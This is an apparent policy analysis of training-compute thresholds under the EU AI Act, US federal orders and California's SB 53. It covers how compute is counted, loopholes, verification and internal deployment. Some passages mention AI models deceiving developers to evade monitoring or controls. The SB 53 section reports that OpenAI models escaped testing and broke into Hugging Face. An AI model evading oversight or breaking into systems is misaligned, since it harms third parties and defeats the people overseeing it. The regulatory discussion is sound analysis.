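The formula is simple for a single training run, but developers now build models through many runs, often with help from other models. The EU starts from Recital 111 of the AI Act, which counts computation used for activities meant to improve a model's capabilities before deployment, including pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. The 2025 guidelines turn this into a general rule with a list of exceptions. President Biden's executive order, which is no longer in force, set a compute threshold without comparable counting rules.

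#### Post-training

In 2024 Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pre-training. They argued that the scaling laws describe pre-training, and that fine-tuning usually added about 1% to the total and at most about 14% in the large models they knew of. Developers and their customers also fine-tune the same model repeatedly, and recounting the compute each time would be a heavy burden. By the end of that year, the model-sharing site Hugging Face listed more than 80,000 modified versions of Llama.

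The point about size soon became outdated. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that DeepSeek spent about 20% of R1's compute on post-training. Epoch AI reports that compute for reasoning training, a kind of post-training that teaches models to work through problems, was growing about tenfold every three to five months and could soon make up most of the total. In the 2025 study, which he also co-authored, Heim supports counting all computation that directly updates the final model's parameters. The EU's decision to include post-training now looks right, although it makes the total harder to calculate.

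#### Synthetic data

Synthetic data is training material that a model has produced. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a developer must count the computation used to generate it, unless the data is publicly accessible. This includes the computation for data the developer rejects. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, it counts the computation for all 100, because it had to generate them all to find those ten.

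Generating synthetic data can take a lot of compute. Epoch AI estimates that it took about 25% of the pre-training compute budget for Microsoft's phi-4, an unusually high share. Erben and colleagues would normally leave this computation out because, they argue, a dataset can be reused for other models and an auditor can't easily tell which model generated it. They concede that this is hard to reconcile with Recital 111. Under the Commission's exception for public data, a developer could apparently lower its compute total by publishing its synthetic data, although its competitors could then use the data too.

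#### Discarded runs

The Frontier Model Forum, the Commission, and Erben and colleagues all exclude failed experiments and abandoned versions from the compute count. What a team learns from a failed run may well improve the next model, but that knowledge reaches the model through the researchers, as does everything they have read. The Commission's exclusion settles, for the EU, the question of failed runs, which Ball and Ramakrishnan thought companies could exploit. The Commission also excludes safety testing and operations that a developer repeats only to save memory.

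The count is less clear when a company stops a training run halfway and starts a new one. The first half counts if the new run starts from the saved parameters, because it is then part of the new model, but not if the new run starts from scratch.

#### Merged and reused models

When a developer combines the weights of several models, or starts from existing weights, the European Commission includes the compute that produced those weights in the new model's total. Erben and colleagues agree for ordinary merging but would count a shared starting model only once. They disagree with the Commission about mixture-of-experts models built from existing ones. Adding up ten models of 10^25 FLOP each would give 10^26 FLOP, but Erben and colleagues would count only the largest model's compute, 10^25 FLOP, because combining the models doesn't multiply their abilities by ten. They admit that a developer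 could exploit this by hiding compute in several slightly smaller models.

The Frontier Model Forum counts components as one model only if the developer has trained them together, at least in part. A chatbot and a separately trained safety filter that work together are therefore two models, each with its own compute total.

The largest gap is in distillation, where a new model (the student) learns from the outputs of another (the teacher). The Commission does not count the compute used to train the teacher. Suppose a company trains a teacher with 5 × 10^25 FLOP and distils it into a student with 5 × 10^24. The student's total includes the compute for its own training and for any private synthetic data the teacher generated for it, but not the teacher's 5 × 10^25, so it may well stay under the EU threshold. The Commission also leaves out the compute used to train reward models, which score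 a model's answers during reinforcement learning.

Drawing the line there is practical because, as Erben and colleagues point out, nobody knows how to determine what share of a teacher model's training ended up in the student. A developer that bought the teacher's outputs from another company probably doesn't know how much compute the teacher's training used.

#### Runs split across sites or companies

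Spreading a run over several data centres doesn't change the total. The first formula doesn't include location, and with the second the developer adds up the chips at every site. But no single provider of computing power sees the whole run. *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, a 2025 paper on this problem, calls deliberate splitting "compute structuring". It cites INTELLECT-1, a model trained over the internet, whose sites had to synchronise only once every 38 minutes. Cloud companies might notice the traffic between sites, but only if they shared information with one another. It is uncertain, according to the paper, how likely anyone is to try compute structuring.

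If one company pre-trains a model and another continues training it, Erben and colleagues would add the compute used by both. The EU has a separate test, based on one-third of the original compute, for when the second company takes on a provider's duties.

### Four loopholes and their proposed remedies

Some techniques make a model more capable without a matching increase in its officially counted training compute. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, examine four of them and propose a remedy for each. They wrote while the executive order was still in force and before the Commission published its guidelines.

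| Technique | Estimated effect on training compute | Proposed remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy fine-tuning | Extra training may go uncounted | Count fine-tuning once it exceeds 15% of the original compute |
| Reusing a trained model as a teacher | Up to about 10 times less | Cover the student if its teacher is above the threshold, or lower the threshold tenfold |
| Expanding a smaller trained model | 20% to 76% less | Lower the threshold to a half, or more cautiously to a fifth |
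| More computation at the time of use | About 100 times less | Convert the extra computation into training compute and add it |

The fine-tuning loophole in the American order would have let a developer train a model to just below 10^26 operations, then continue training it and call that fine-tuning. The 15% remedy is meant to distinguish this from the ordinary fine-tuning that thousands of people do. Pistillo and Villalobos derive the figure from a scaling law. Loss varies by about 1% by chance, so they look for a 2% improvement, which takes about 14.4% more compute (0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144).

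That is a reasonable test of whether a model has improved at all, but a poor test of whether it has become dangerous. Pistillo and Villalobos themselves mention a method that greatly improved performance on some tasks with only 0.1% to 1% of the original compute. The rule would also miss some models whose total compute is over the American threshold. If a model was trained with 9 × 10^25 operations and fine-tuned with another 1.1 × 10^25, the fine-tuning would not count because it is only 12% of the original.

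Reuse covers distillation and two related reinforcement learning methods, in which a model that already knows the task helps a new one learn faster. Pistillo and Villalobos also describe an "incognito" teacher, which a company trains above the threshold, never launches, and uses only to produce a smaller model for sale. Their first remedy would cover the smaller model because of its teacher, but the Commission's guidelines, published a few months later, exclude the teacher's training from the count.

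Their second remedy, a tenfold lower threshold for reused models, would be 10^24 FLOP in the EU. Of the five invented systems, it would cover the start-up's model, which was trained with 5 × 10^24 FLOP. However, tenfold is near the top of the savings they report. In one comparison they plot, the best distilled models needed 60% less compute, only a 2.5-fold saving. A flat tenfold cut in the threshold would therefore cover many models that saved much less compute by learning from teacher models.

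Expansion means adding new, untrained parameters to a trained model and then training the larger network, which learns faster because part of it already works. The EU would probably add together the compute used in both stages. This would still leave a loophole, because expansion produces a model as good as one trained from scratch with more compute. Only a lower threshold would account for this.

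#### Computation at the time of use

The fourth technique, having a model generate longer reasoning or many answers and choosing the best, is the hardest to fit into a training threshold. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times as much computation per request can replace about a 100-fold increase in training compute. In mathematics and programming, it can replace a 1,000- to 10,000-fold increase, but this requires 100,000 to a million times as much computation per request.

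Under their remedy, a model trained with 10^24 operations would count as a 10^26 model if its developer ran it with 1,000 times the normal computation per request. They acknowledge that this rule would be hard to enforce for mathematics and programming, where so many smaller models could qualify. Avoiding the threshold this way would also be expensive, since the developer would pay for the extra computation on every request.

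The total would also no longer depend on the model alone, since the same weights could fall below or above the threshold depending on a customer's settings. Erben and colleagues exclude computation by later users from the threshold partly because other people decide how much to use after the developer has finished. *Beyond Training* (2026), a study of how governments might regulate inference, finds that every existing threshold regime attaches its duties to training compute and none to inference.

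The remedies are all harder to apply than a single threshold, which needs only one number. A regulator would also have to know whether the developer distilled the model, expanded it or trained it from scratch, and companies guard this information more closely than the number of chips they own.

### Who can check the figure

Developers count their own training compute, and nobody else can currently fully verify the figure. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that no existing regime has an independent technical way to confirm that a reported figure is accurate or that a company has disclosed all its relevant runs.

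In the EU, the Commission has the best access. Developers of general-purpose models must document their training compute and provide the information on request, and the Commission has been able to enforce this with fines since August 2026. It can ask for the inputs to both formulas and compare the results. Erben and colleagues would treat a gap of more than ten times as evidence of a breach. But honest estimates can differ by a factor of two, so this check would miss a developer that reported a model slightly above the threshold as slightly below it. It would also miss a developer that falsified both sets of inputs consistently.

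Cloud companies could confirm the scale of a training run from their billing records. But about 75% of data centres are outside Europe, so the EU would need other governments to cooperate or companies to volunteer the records.

A regulator can also check a developer's reported compute against the model's test results. If the model does much better than its reported compute would predict, the developer may have left something out of the report or found a better method. The regulator can't tell which from test scores alone. Erben and colleagues suggest using such results to decide whom to investigate, along with protected channels for whistleblowers.

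Finding a training run that nobody has reported is harder still. Regulators could map large computing clusters from company announcements, chip sales, energy use and satellite images, which would show who can train a very large model but not whether they have done so. Chips that log their own activity for inspectors would give stronger proof, but they were not available when Erben and colleagues wrote in 2025.

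Much of this information stays secret even when a regulator has it. The European Commission promises to protect trade secrets and confidential business information that it obtains through supervision. Developers are usually most protective of a model's architecture and the size of its training dataset, both of which the first formula requires. Chip counts and running times are less sensitive, which is one reason Erben and colleagues prefer the second formula. Anyone can repeat the calculation for Llama 3.1 405B because Meta published the inputs, but outsiders have to estimate them for most leading closed models.

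## The European Union: a compute presumption joined to a market test

The EU's strictest rules for AI models apply only when a provider places a general-purpose model on the Union market and the model has "high-impact capabilities", which the AI Act presumes if training it took more than 10^25 FLOP. The market condition resembles China's public-service trigger. It also applies to providers of less capable general-purpose models, who have lighter duties, mainly on documentation and copyright.

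### Placing a model on the market

A provider places a model on the market when it first supplies it for distribution or use in the Union "in the course of a commercial activity", whether or not anyone pays. The provider can be based anywhere. Examples in the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines include access through an API, a download from a public repository, a mobile app and a chatbot on a website. The guidelines don't bind providers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

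A provider also meets the EU's market condition by copying a model onto a customer's own infrastructure. One business customer is therefore enough, and nobody has to decide who counts as "the public." Sales to hospitals and banks for internal use would meet the condition, though they may well fall outside China's Interim Measures.

A developer outside Europe might sell its model only to another foreign company, which then builds a product for Europeans. Once that product reaches the Union market, the Commission considers the model to be on the market too and treats the developer as its provider. If the developer has clearly ruled out use in the Union, the company that brought the product to Europe becomes the provider instead, though it may know very little about how the developer trained the model.

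### What counts as general-purpose

Article 3(63) of the Act defines a general-purpose model as one that "displays significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. The definition has no numerical threshold, so the Commission added one in its guidelines. Under the guidelines, a model probably qualifies if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or generate images or video from text.

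The figure comes from Recital 98, one of the introductory paragraphs that explain the reasons for the Act. It describes models with at least a billion parameters, trained on a large amount of data, as general. With six operations per parameter per token, a model of that size reaches 10^23 FLOP after about 17 trillion tokens, slightly more text than Meta used for the far larger Llama 3.1 405B. So the Commission has in mind a small model trained on a great deal of text. Its April 2025 working paper had proposed 10^22, according to a comparison by the law firm Orrick (*EU Commission*, 2025). The Commission raised the figure because its examples below 10^23 were research models from universities and non-profits, which it considered unrepresentative of what the Act should cover.

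The 10^23 FLOP threshold is only indicative, and there are exceptions above and below it. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP that only transcribes speech is not general-purpose, while a model below the threshold would be if it could, exceptionally, do a wide range of tasks well. The recipe website's chatbot, at 10^22 FLOP, is almost certainly not general-purpose. Since August 2026, its operator has had to tell users that they are talking to an AI (Xinhua, *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2*, 2026), but that duty applies to chatbots regardless of compute. The university's biological model used more than 10^23 FLOP but doesn't generate language. The Commission's closest example is a model of weather patterns, which it says is not general-purpose.

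### High-impact capabilities

Under the current text of Article 51 on the European Commission's website, a model is classed as one "with systemic risk" if it has high-impact capabilities or if the Commission decides that it has equivalent capabilities or impact. The 10^25 presumption applies to the first condition.

High-impact capabilities are those that "match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models". This standard is relative, and the Commission expects it to rise as models improve, but the compute threshold stays at 10^25 until someone amends it. A model that crosses the threshold several years after the law was drafted may therefore be far less capable than the most advanced models.

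The mismatch also affects models below the threshold. On a strict reading, a model that matches the best in the world belongs to the class whatever its compute, because under the Commission's guidelines a model joins the class as soon as it meets either condition. But Article 51 leaves the Commission to specify the benchmarks for measuring capability, and it had not done so when it wrote the guidelines. Until it does, it considers providers obliged to notify it only if they train a model past 10^25 FLOP or heavily modify a model already in the class. The start-up's very capable model, trained at 5 × 10^24 FLOP, might therefore be in the class without the start-up having to notify the Commission.

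#### Notification and the right to contest

Article 52 gives providers two weeks to notify the Commission, and that period can start months before the model exists, because the Commission expects providers to estimate total training compute before the main pre-training run. A provider whose estimate is below 10^25 FLOP must keep monitoring the total, even after release. For example, a model trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP would exceed the threshold if its provider later trained it with another 2 × 10^24 FLOP.

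A provider contests the presumption in its notification and has the burden of proof. The European Commission asks for benchmark results, or forecasts of them if the model is unfinished, and strongly advises adding details such as the architecture, the number of parameters and the training data. It also considers how far the model exceeds the threshold, so a provider whose model was trained with 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP should have an easier case than one whose model was trained with 10^26.

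A provider can't contest the presumption by pointing to its safeguards. If a model could help someone make a weapon but its developer has trained it to refuse, the Commission still treats the risk as present and the refusal as a way of managing it. This seems right, because users can sometimes get around safeguards. The provider's duties continue while it contests the presumption, and end only when the Commission tells it that its arguments are accepted. The provider must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially.

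#### Designation below the threshold

The Commission can also designate a model on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. It must apply the criteria in Annex XIII. Recital 111 gives examples: the quality or size of the training data, the number of business and end users, the kinds of input and output, the model's autonomy and scalability, and the tools it can use. Some of these concern a model's reach rather than its training, so a model with very many users could qualify even if it was trained with modest compute.

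A designated provider's duties begin when it learns of the decision. After six months, it can ask for a reassessment, but only if it has new reasons. A provider that crossed the 10^25 threshold and failed to notify the Commission is worse off, because its duties began at the crossing and the Commission can fine it for the omission.

Designation is the EU's main remedy for an efficient but dangerous model. It is slower than a threshold because the Commission first has to learn that the model exists and gather evidence about it. The Commission can also designate only general-purpose models, so it could not designate the university's biological model, however dangerous that model was.

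### When someone who modifies a model becomes its provider

The Act doesn't specify when someone who fine-tunes another company's model becomes the provider of a new one. The Commission says the modification must significantly change the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third as much compute as training the original model.

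If the original model was trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, the modifier would become a provider by using more than 10^25 FLOP. The Commission made the threshold relative because training on a given amount of new data takes more compute in a larger model. If the modifier doesn't know the original model's training compute and can't estimate it, the threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP for models with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 FLOP for others. In the example, such a modifier would become a provider at about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the threshold for one who knows the figure.

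A modifier that passes the test usually has duties only for its own changes. But if the original model was in the systemic-risk class, the modified model is also presumed to have high-impact capabilities, and the modifier must notify the Commission and take on the full duties for that class.

The test applies only to anyone other than the original provider. As Orrick notes, further training by the original provider never produces a new model under the guidelines, so the provider can't restart the compute count by calling that training a modification.

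The Commission admits that few modifications currently reach the one-third threshold. Among the invented systems, the owner of the private copy removed its safeguards with 10^20 FLOP, 100,000 times less than the threshold. Yet removing safeguards could greatly change a model's systemic risk, and the test is supposed to detect such changes. The Commission explicitly allows exceptions to the 10^23 threshold when it gives the wrong result, but sets out none for the one-third threshold. It justifies the one-third rule by arguing that the original provider can't reasonably foresee the effects of very large modifications, which suggests that the provider should foresee and plan for the effects of small ones.

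### Models that a company never releases

The most disputed question about the EU trigger is whether the Act covers a model that its developer uses but never releases. Four passages are relevant to it.

| Passage | Effect |
|---|---|
| Article 2(6) | Excludes models and systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development |
| Article 2(8) | Excludes research, testing and development before a model is on the market or a system is in service |
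| Article 3(63) | Leaves models used for research, development or prototyping before market release out of the definition of a general-purpose model |
| Recital 97 | Applies the duties once a model is on the market, exempts some internal use, and treats some models inside a company's own systems as on the market |

Some points are fairly clear. A laboratory has no duties under the Act for a model that it trains, tests and then deletes, or for one that it builds purely for science and uses for nothing else. A company that intends to sell its model can't use these exclusions to put off all its duties until launch, because it must notify early, and providers of models with systemic risk must also manage risks during development.

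The dispute is over whether the Act covers a general-purpose model that a company uses internally. Article 2(1) applies the Act to those who place AI systems on the market or put them into service, but for general-purpose models it mentions only placing on the market. "Putting into service" includes a provider's own use. The drafters used the phrase for systems but not for models in the same sentence, which is a good reason to think that internal use of a model is outside the Act. *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, takes the view that the Act regulates only models placed on the EU market.

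*Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) makes the most detailed case that the Act covers models used only inside the company that developed them, while acknowledging that the question is open. Employees rarely use a model on its own, because engineers first build it into a system with tools, permissions and access to the company's code. If the company then supplies that system for its own use in the Union, it has put the system into service. Under Recital 97, a provider that integrates its own model into its own system and puts the system into service should count as having placed the model on the market, which would bring the model under the Act.

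The argument is clever, and the Commission repeats the sentence from Recital 97 in its guidelines. But a recital can help interpret an article, not override it, and the wording of this article supports the opposite reading. Pistillo answers that, under the plain reading, the Act would oddly cover a weak internal system built on a specialised model but not a strong one built on a general-purpose model.

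Recital 97 leaves unclear whether the most capable models can qualify for the internal-use exemption. It exempts a provider's own model used for "purely internal processes" if these are not essential for providing a product or service to others and don't affect people's rights, but adds that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties. This could mean that the most capable models never get the exemption. However, one could answer that a model must meet the definition of a general-purpose model before it can have systemic risk, and that the definition excludes models still in research and development.

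The Commission's guidelines state part of the exemption in reverse. They count internal use as placing a model on the market if that use is essential for providing a product or service to others, or if it affects the rights of people in the Union. A developer that screens job applicants in Dublin with an unreleased model would probably be covered. It is less clear whether a developer is covered when an unreleased model writes much of the code for its next public chatbot. The developer could say that the model is convenient rather than essential, though this gets less plausible as the model does more of the work.

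A developer might also call such work research. Pistillo reads the exclusion in Article 2(6) narrowly, because it covers only models developed specifically and solely for scientific research. Recital 25 adds that other systems used for research remain subject to the Act. A general-purpose model that also drafts contracts for the legal department would not qualify for the exclusion. A version trained only to do AI research might qualify, if commercial engineering counts as "scientific".

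A further difficulty is that the very large internal model, trained with 10^27 FLOP, might run entirely in the United States, with no use "in the Union". Pistillo points out that the Act applies to foreign companies when the output of their AI systems is used in the Union, for instance when an American developer shares its system's research results with staff in Europe. That would be a rather weak basis for regulating a model on another continent, and a company could avoid being covered in this way by not sharing the results.

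Lawyers still disagree about whether the Act covers models kept in-house. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns companies not to assume that it doesn't. This is sound advice, since the Commission has already said that the Act covers some internal uses, but it would be equally unwise for a government to assume that it covers all of them.

### The 2026 amendments and the start of enforcement

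The EU did not clarify these passages when it amended the Act in 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of 8 July, entered into force on 27 July and left Articles 2(6), 2(8), 3(63) and 51 to 55 unchanged. It is best known for postponing the rules for high-risk AI systems because, according to its recitals, standards and national authorities were not ready in time.

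One amendment, the new Article 75, could still matter for internal use. It gives the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body for AI, sole authority over most systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, according to the copy published by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk. If Pistillo's reading prevails, the same office would supervise both the internal system and the model inside it.

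The duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Providers of models already on the market by 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, according to the European Commission. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can now evaluate models, restrict their access to the market, and fine a provider up to 3% of its global turnover or €15 million.

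The AI Office sent providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). By October, the Commission faced criticism over the pace and resourcing of enforcement (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*). Designations and contested cases also require staff.

### Pressure to update the threshold

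Article 51 instructs the Commission to amend the threshold "when necessary" to reflect the state of the art, using a delegated act, a secondary rule that doesn't require a new law. MLex journalist Bertuzzi (2025) reported in July that the Commission would brief member states in September on its plans for an update. France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their companies. Experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio supported a revision combined with a way for providers to rebut the classification. The Act already lets providers contest it, so presumably these experts wanted something easier to use.

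The Commission preferred to keep the threshold separate from its simplification of digital rules, and the amending act did not address it. When the Commission proposed the act in November 2025, the technology lobby group CCIA, whose members include Amazon, Apple and Google, complained that it had missed the chance to raise an "outdated compute threshold" (Euronews, 2025).

By April 2026 the Commission still hadn't committed to updating the threshold. Bertuzzi (2026) wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably pass 10^25 FLOP in the following months. The consolidated text of 27 July kept that figure, and as far as public reporting shows, the Commission had not changed it by early December.

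There is a strong case for a change under the Act's own provisions. The class is meant for models as capable as the most advanced, and providers are supposed to contest the presumption only "exceptionally". If tens of models cross the threshold and many are ordinary, providers will routinely contest the presumption, and handling these challenges will take officials away from looking for dangerous models below the threshold.

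Raising the threshold would fix only the over-inclusion. At 10^26, the Commission would have fewer harmless models to review, but the start-up's model would be at a twentieth of the threshold instead of half. Article 51 also requires the Commission to add benchmarks and indicators of capability when necessary. Good ones could bring the start-up's model into the systemic-risk category and help remove a large but unremarkable one.

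## The United States: reporting thresholds and California's frontier developers

In the EU, a developer generally has duties only once its model reaches the market, though some of those duties then apply to how the model was trained. In the United States, by contrast, a 2023 federal order required companies to report large training runs whether or not they planned to release anything. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers a developer as soon as it starts such a run. New York and Illinois have adopted nearly the same trigger in laws that take effect in January 2027.

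### The federal order of 2023

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. It covered "dual-use foundation models", which it defined mostly by ability. Such a model had tens of billions of parameters and a wide range of uses. It also performed well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that seriously threaten security. The examples were helping to make biological or other weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws, and evading human control. A model could meet the definition even if it had safeguards against misuse.

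Since a developer can test for these abilities only after training, the order directed the Commerce Department to define technical conditions for reporting, and set interim conditions to apply until it did. One interim condition covered models trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, or more than 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. The order therefore used compute in place of a definition based on danger, and the drafters expected officials to revise the threshold regularly.

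Under the other interim condition, a company had to report a computing cluster if its machines were in a single data centre, had network connections faster than 100 gigabits per second, and could in theory perform 10^20 operations per second for AI training. That is about 101,000 Nvidia H100 chips at the peak speed used in the European Commission's worked example, or about half as many at 8-bit precision, where the chip is about twice as fast. A cluster at the threshold running at 40% of its peak would reach 10^26 operations in about 29 days.

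The hardware condition applied to companies that had trained no models, including cloud companies that only rented out their chips. The government would have learned from their reports where very large training runs were possible.

Developers had to report what they were training or planned to train, how they protected the work from theft, who held the weights, and how the model did in red-team tests, in which testers try to make it misbehave. These requirements applied whether or not the model was launched, so the developer of the very large internal model among the five invented systems, at 10^27 FLOP, would have had to report it while still planning it.

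The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that lets the president demand information from industry for national defence. In January 2024 the White House announced that the Commerce Department was using this power to compel reports. Companies only had to inform the government, so one that reported a dangerous model could still finish training and release it.

#### The proposed rule and the revocation

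In September 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-control agency, proposed requiring American companies, and others located in the country, to report every quarter any training run above 10^26 operations that was under way or planned within six months. The proposal kept the threshold of 10^20 operations per second for computing clusters but raised the network-speed threshold to 300 gigabits per second. A company planning a large training run for March would therefore have had to report it the previous autumn, in most cases earlier than under the EU's two-week notification rule.

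The rule never took effect. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before the Commerce Department had made the rule final. Because the duty rested on an executive order, a new president could end it by signing another. The revocation didn't depend on any finding that 10^26 was the wrong figure or that compute was a poor trigger.

#### What Washington requires now

An executive order has since directed federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that interfere with a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025).

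In June 2026 the White House issued a further order, on innovation and security in advanced AI, and Representatives Obernolte and Trahan circulated a bipartisan draft bill, the Great American AI Act. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) discusses a blueprint that a frontier developer published the same week. The blueprint proposed that Congress write the California, New York and Illinois laws into federal law and then stop the states from regulating further. If Congress did this, the states' trigger would probably become the national one.

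Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) reported in *Policy can still work on short timelines* on 20 November that members of Congress had just outlined a revised FRONTIER Act and a new SAFE AI Act. They called the prospects for federal legislation within a few months "grim", though far from hopeless. As far as public reporting shows, no developer currently has a federal duty to report a model because of its training compute.

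### Who is a frontier developer in California

SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, uses training compute to define a "frontier developer" and revenue to determine which frontier developers are "large". AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) defines a foundation model as one trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many different tasks. A foundation model trained using more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations is a frontier model. The figure and wording match those in Biden's order.

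#### What counts towards 10^26

The federal order didn't specify whether later training counted. Under SB 53, the total includes compute from the original training run and from any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification that the developer applies to an earlier foundation model. The law sets no minimum for counting fine-tuning, such as the 15% that Pistillo and Villalobos proposed.

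The total depends on which model the developer builds on. Suppose a company trains a base model with 6 × 10^25 operations and makes version 1 from it with another 2 × 10^25. If it makes version 2 by training version 1 for a further 3 × 10^25, version 2 has a total of 1.1 × 10^26 and is a frontier model. If it instead applies the same 3 × 10^25 to the base model, the total is only 9 × 10^25, and version 2 is not a frontier model. Version 2 might be about equally capable either way.

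SB 53 lacks the European Commission's detailed rules for counting training compute. For example, it doesn't mention synthetic data or the training of a teacher model in distillation. A developer could reasonably report different totals for the same model to the EU and California, although this matters less while the two thresholds differ by a factor of ten.

#### When a developer is covered

A frontier developer is a person who has "trained, or initiated the training of," a frontier model and who has used, or intends to use, enough compute to cross the threshold. A company that plans a run of 2 × 10^26 operations is therefore covered from the first day of the run, when it has used almost no compute, but not while it is still buying chips and collecting data. The federal order applied somewhat earlier because it also covered plans.

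A developer's intention is harder to verify than the total compute used in a finished run. A developer could say it meant to stop at 9 × 10^25 operations and kept going because the results were good. But such a run takes months and has to be budgeted, so emails, chip reservations and plans for the training data would usually show what the company expected.

A frontier *model* is one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations, so, read literally, the definition excludes a half-trained model, even though its developer is already a frontier *developer*. This could matter if a model escaped its developer's control at 5 × 10^25 operations, because the duty to report incidents covers only frontier models. The better reading is probably that a model counts as soon as its developer starts a run meant to cross the threshold. Otherwise the words "initiated the training of" would have very little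 effect for a company's first such model.

#### The revenue line

A frontier developer is a *large* frontier developer if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. Affiliates are companies under common control, so the whole group's revenue counts when an AI laboratory is part of a large technology group. A developer that first passes $500 million during 2026 becomes large on 1 January 2027.

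The bill originally set this line at $100 million. Raising it was one of several changes made to address opposition, according to *SB 53*, a September 2025 analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. According to the legislature's findings, the aim is to track the most advanced systems without "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier".

Revenue is easy to check, and companies have little reason to keep it down just to avoid an AI law. However, it measures what a company has sold, which can differ greatly from what it can afford. A start-up could raise $5 billion from investors, train a model with 10^27 operations and use it only for its own research, with no sales. It would be well-resourced and at the frontier, but it wouldn't count as a large frontier developer.

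### Duties before release and duties at deployment

SB 53 attaches some duties to the developer's status and others to the deployment of a model.

| Duty | Who has it | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Publish and follow a safety framework | Large frontier developers | Without any release |
| Send the state summaries of assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use | Large frontier developers | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule |
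| Report critical safety incidents | All frontier developers | Within 15 days of discovery, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
| Publish a transparency report | All frontier developers | By the time they deploy a new or substantially modified frontier model |
| Add summaries of risk assessments to that report | Large frontier developers | By the same time |

A developer deploys a model when it lets an outside party use, change or copy the model, or build it into other software. One business customer is enough, as in the EU, and publishing the model's weights also counts. Giving a model to outsiders mainly so that they can help develop or evaluate it doesn't count. This exception addresses closed betas more clearly than China's Interim Measures do, although a company could still claim that a few hundred friendly customers are evaluating its model.

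The safety framework is the main duty that doesn't depend on release. In it, the developer must explain how it secures unreleased weights and manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the people and software overseeing it. The developer must also explain how it reviews its safeguards before it deploys a frontier model "or use[s] it extensively internally", so the law treats extensive internal use as a decision comparable to a launch.

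This trigger works well for the very large internal model among the invented systems. Its developer used 10^27 FLOP to train it and earns billions, so it must have a framework and send the state summaries of the risks from internal use. It doesn't have to publish a transparency report, because it hasn't deployed the model. In the EU, it would still be disputed whether the Act applied at all.

The public might not learn much about the model, because the summaries go confidentially to California's Office of Emergency Services. According to the committee's analysis, an earlier version of the bill would have made the risk assessments for internal models public.

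The law requires much less of developers that aren't large. The start-up with $5 billion from investors and no sales would have to report critical safety incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and the law would protect some of its employees as whistleblowers. It wouldn't need a framework or have to tell the state about its internal use. For unreleased models, the revenue threshold therefore matters almost as much as the compute threshold.

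#### Which incidents count

The duty to report incidents has the broadest reach, but it covers only four kinds of event. Three require actual harm: someone tampers with or steals the weights, causing death or injury; a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm; or the developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The fourth kind requires no harm and occurs when a model, outside a test designed to provoke this, deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk.

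A model that broke into another company's computers and copied some files would probably not meet any of the first three. Whether it met the fourth would depend on whether it had deceived its developer along the way. This gap mattered in practice in the summer of 2026. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI, which had earlier opposed SB 53, asked for a stronger law after its models escaped testing and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face.

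### How SB 53 differs from the vetoed SB 1047

The final version of SB 1047 required both more than 10^26 operations of training compute and a training cost above $100 million. Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024 that a run of that size cost about $70 million. If so, a model just over the compute threshold would have been outside SB 1047, but its developer is a frontier developer under SB 53. The committee calls SB 53 "much narrower than its predecessor", which is true of its duties but not of its basic compute trigger.

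The bills also differ in how they treat people who modify models. AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* has a separate clause for models made by fine-tuning a covered model, if the fine-tuning costs more than $10 million and uses more compute than a threshold set by a state agency. SB 53 has no such clause. Its definition of a frontier developer depends on how much compute "the person" has used or intends to use, so the natural reading is that someone who uses little compute to fine-tune another company's frontier model doesn't become a frontier developer.

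The third difference is who can update the trigger. California's *SB 1047* would have required the Government Operations Agency to update the definition of a covered model by regulation every year, with approval from a new Board of Frontier Models. SB 53 at first had a weaker provision that let the Attorney General adjust by regulation which developers the law covered. The legislature replaced that provision with an annual report of recommendations, so only a new law can now change the 10^26 figure.

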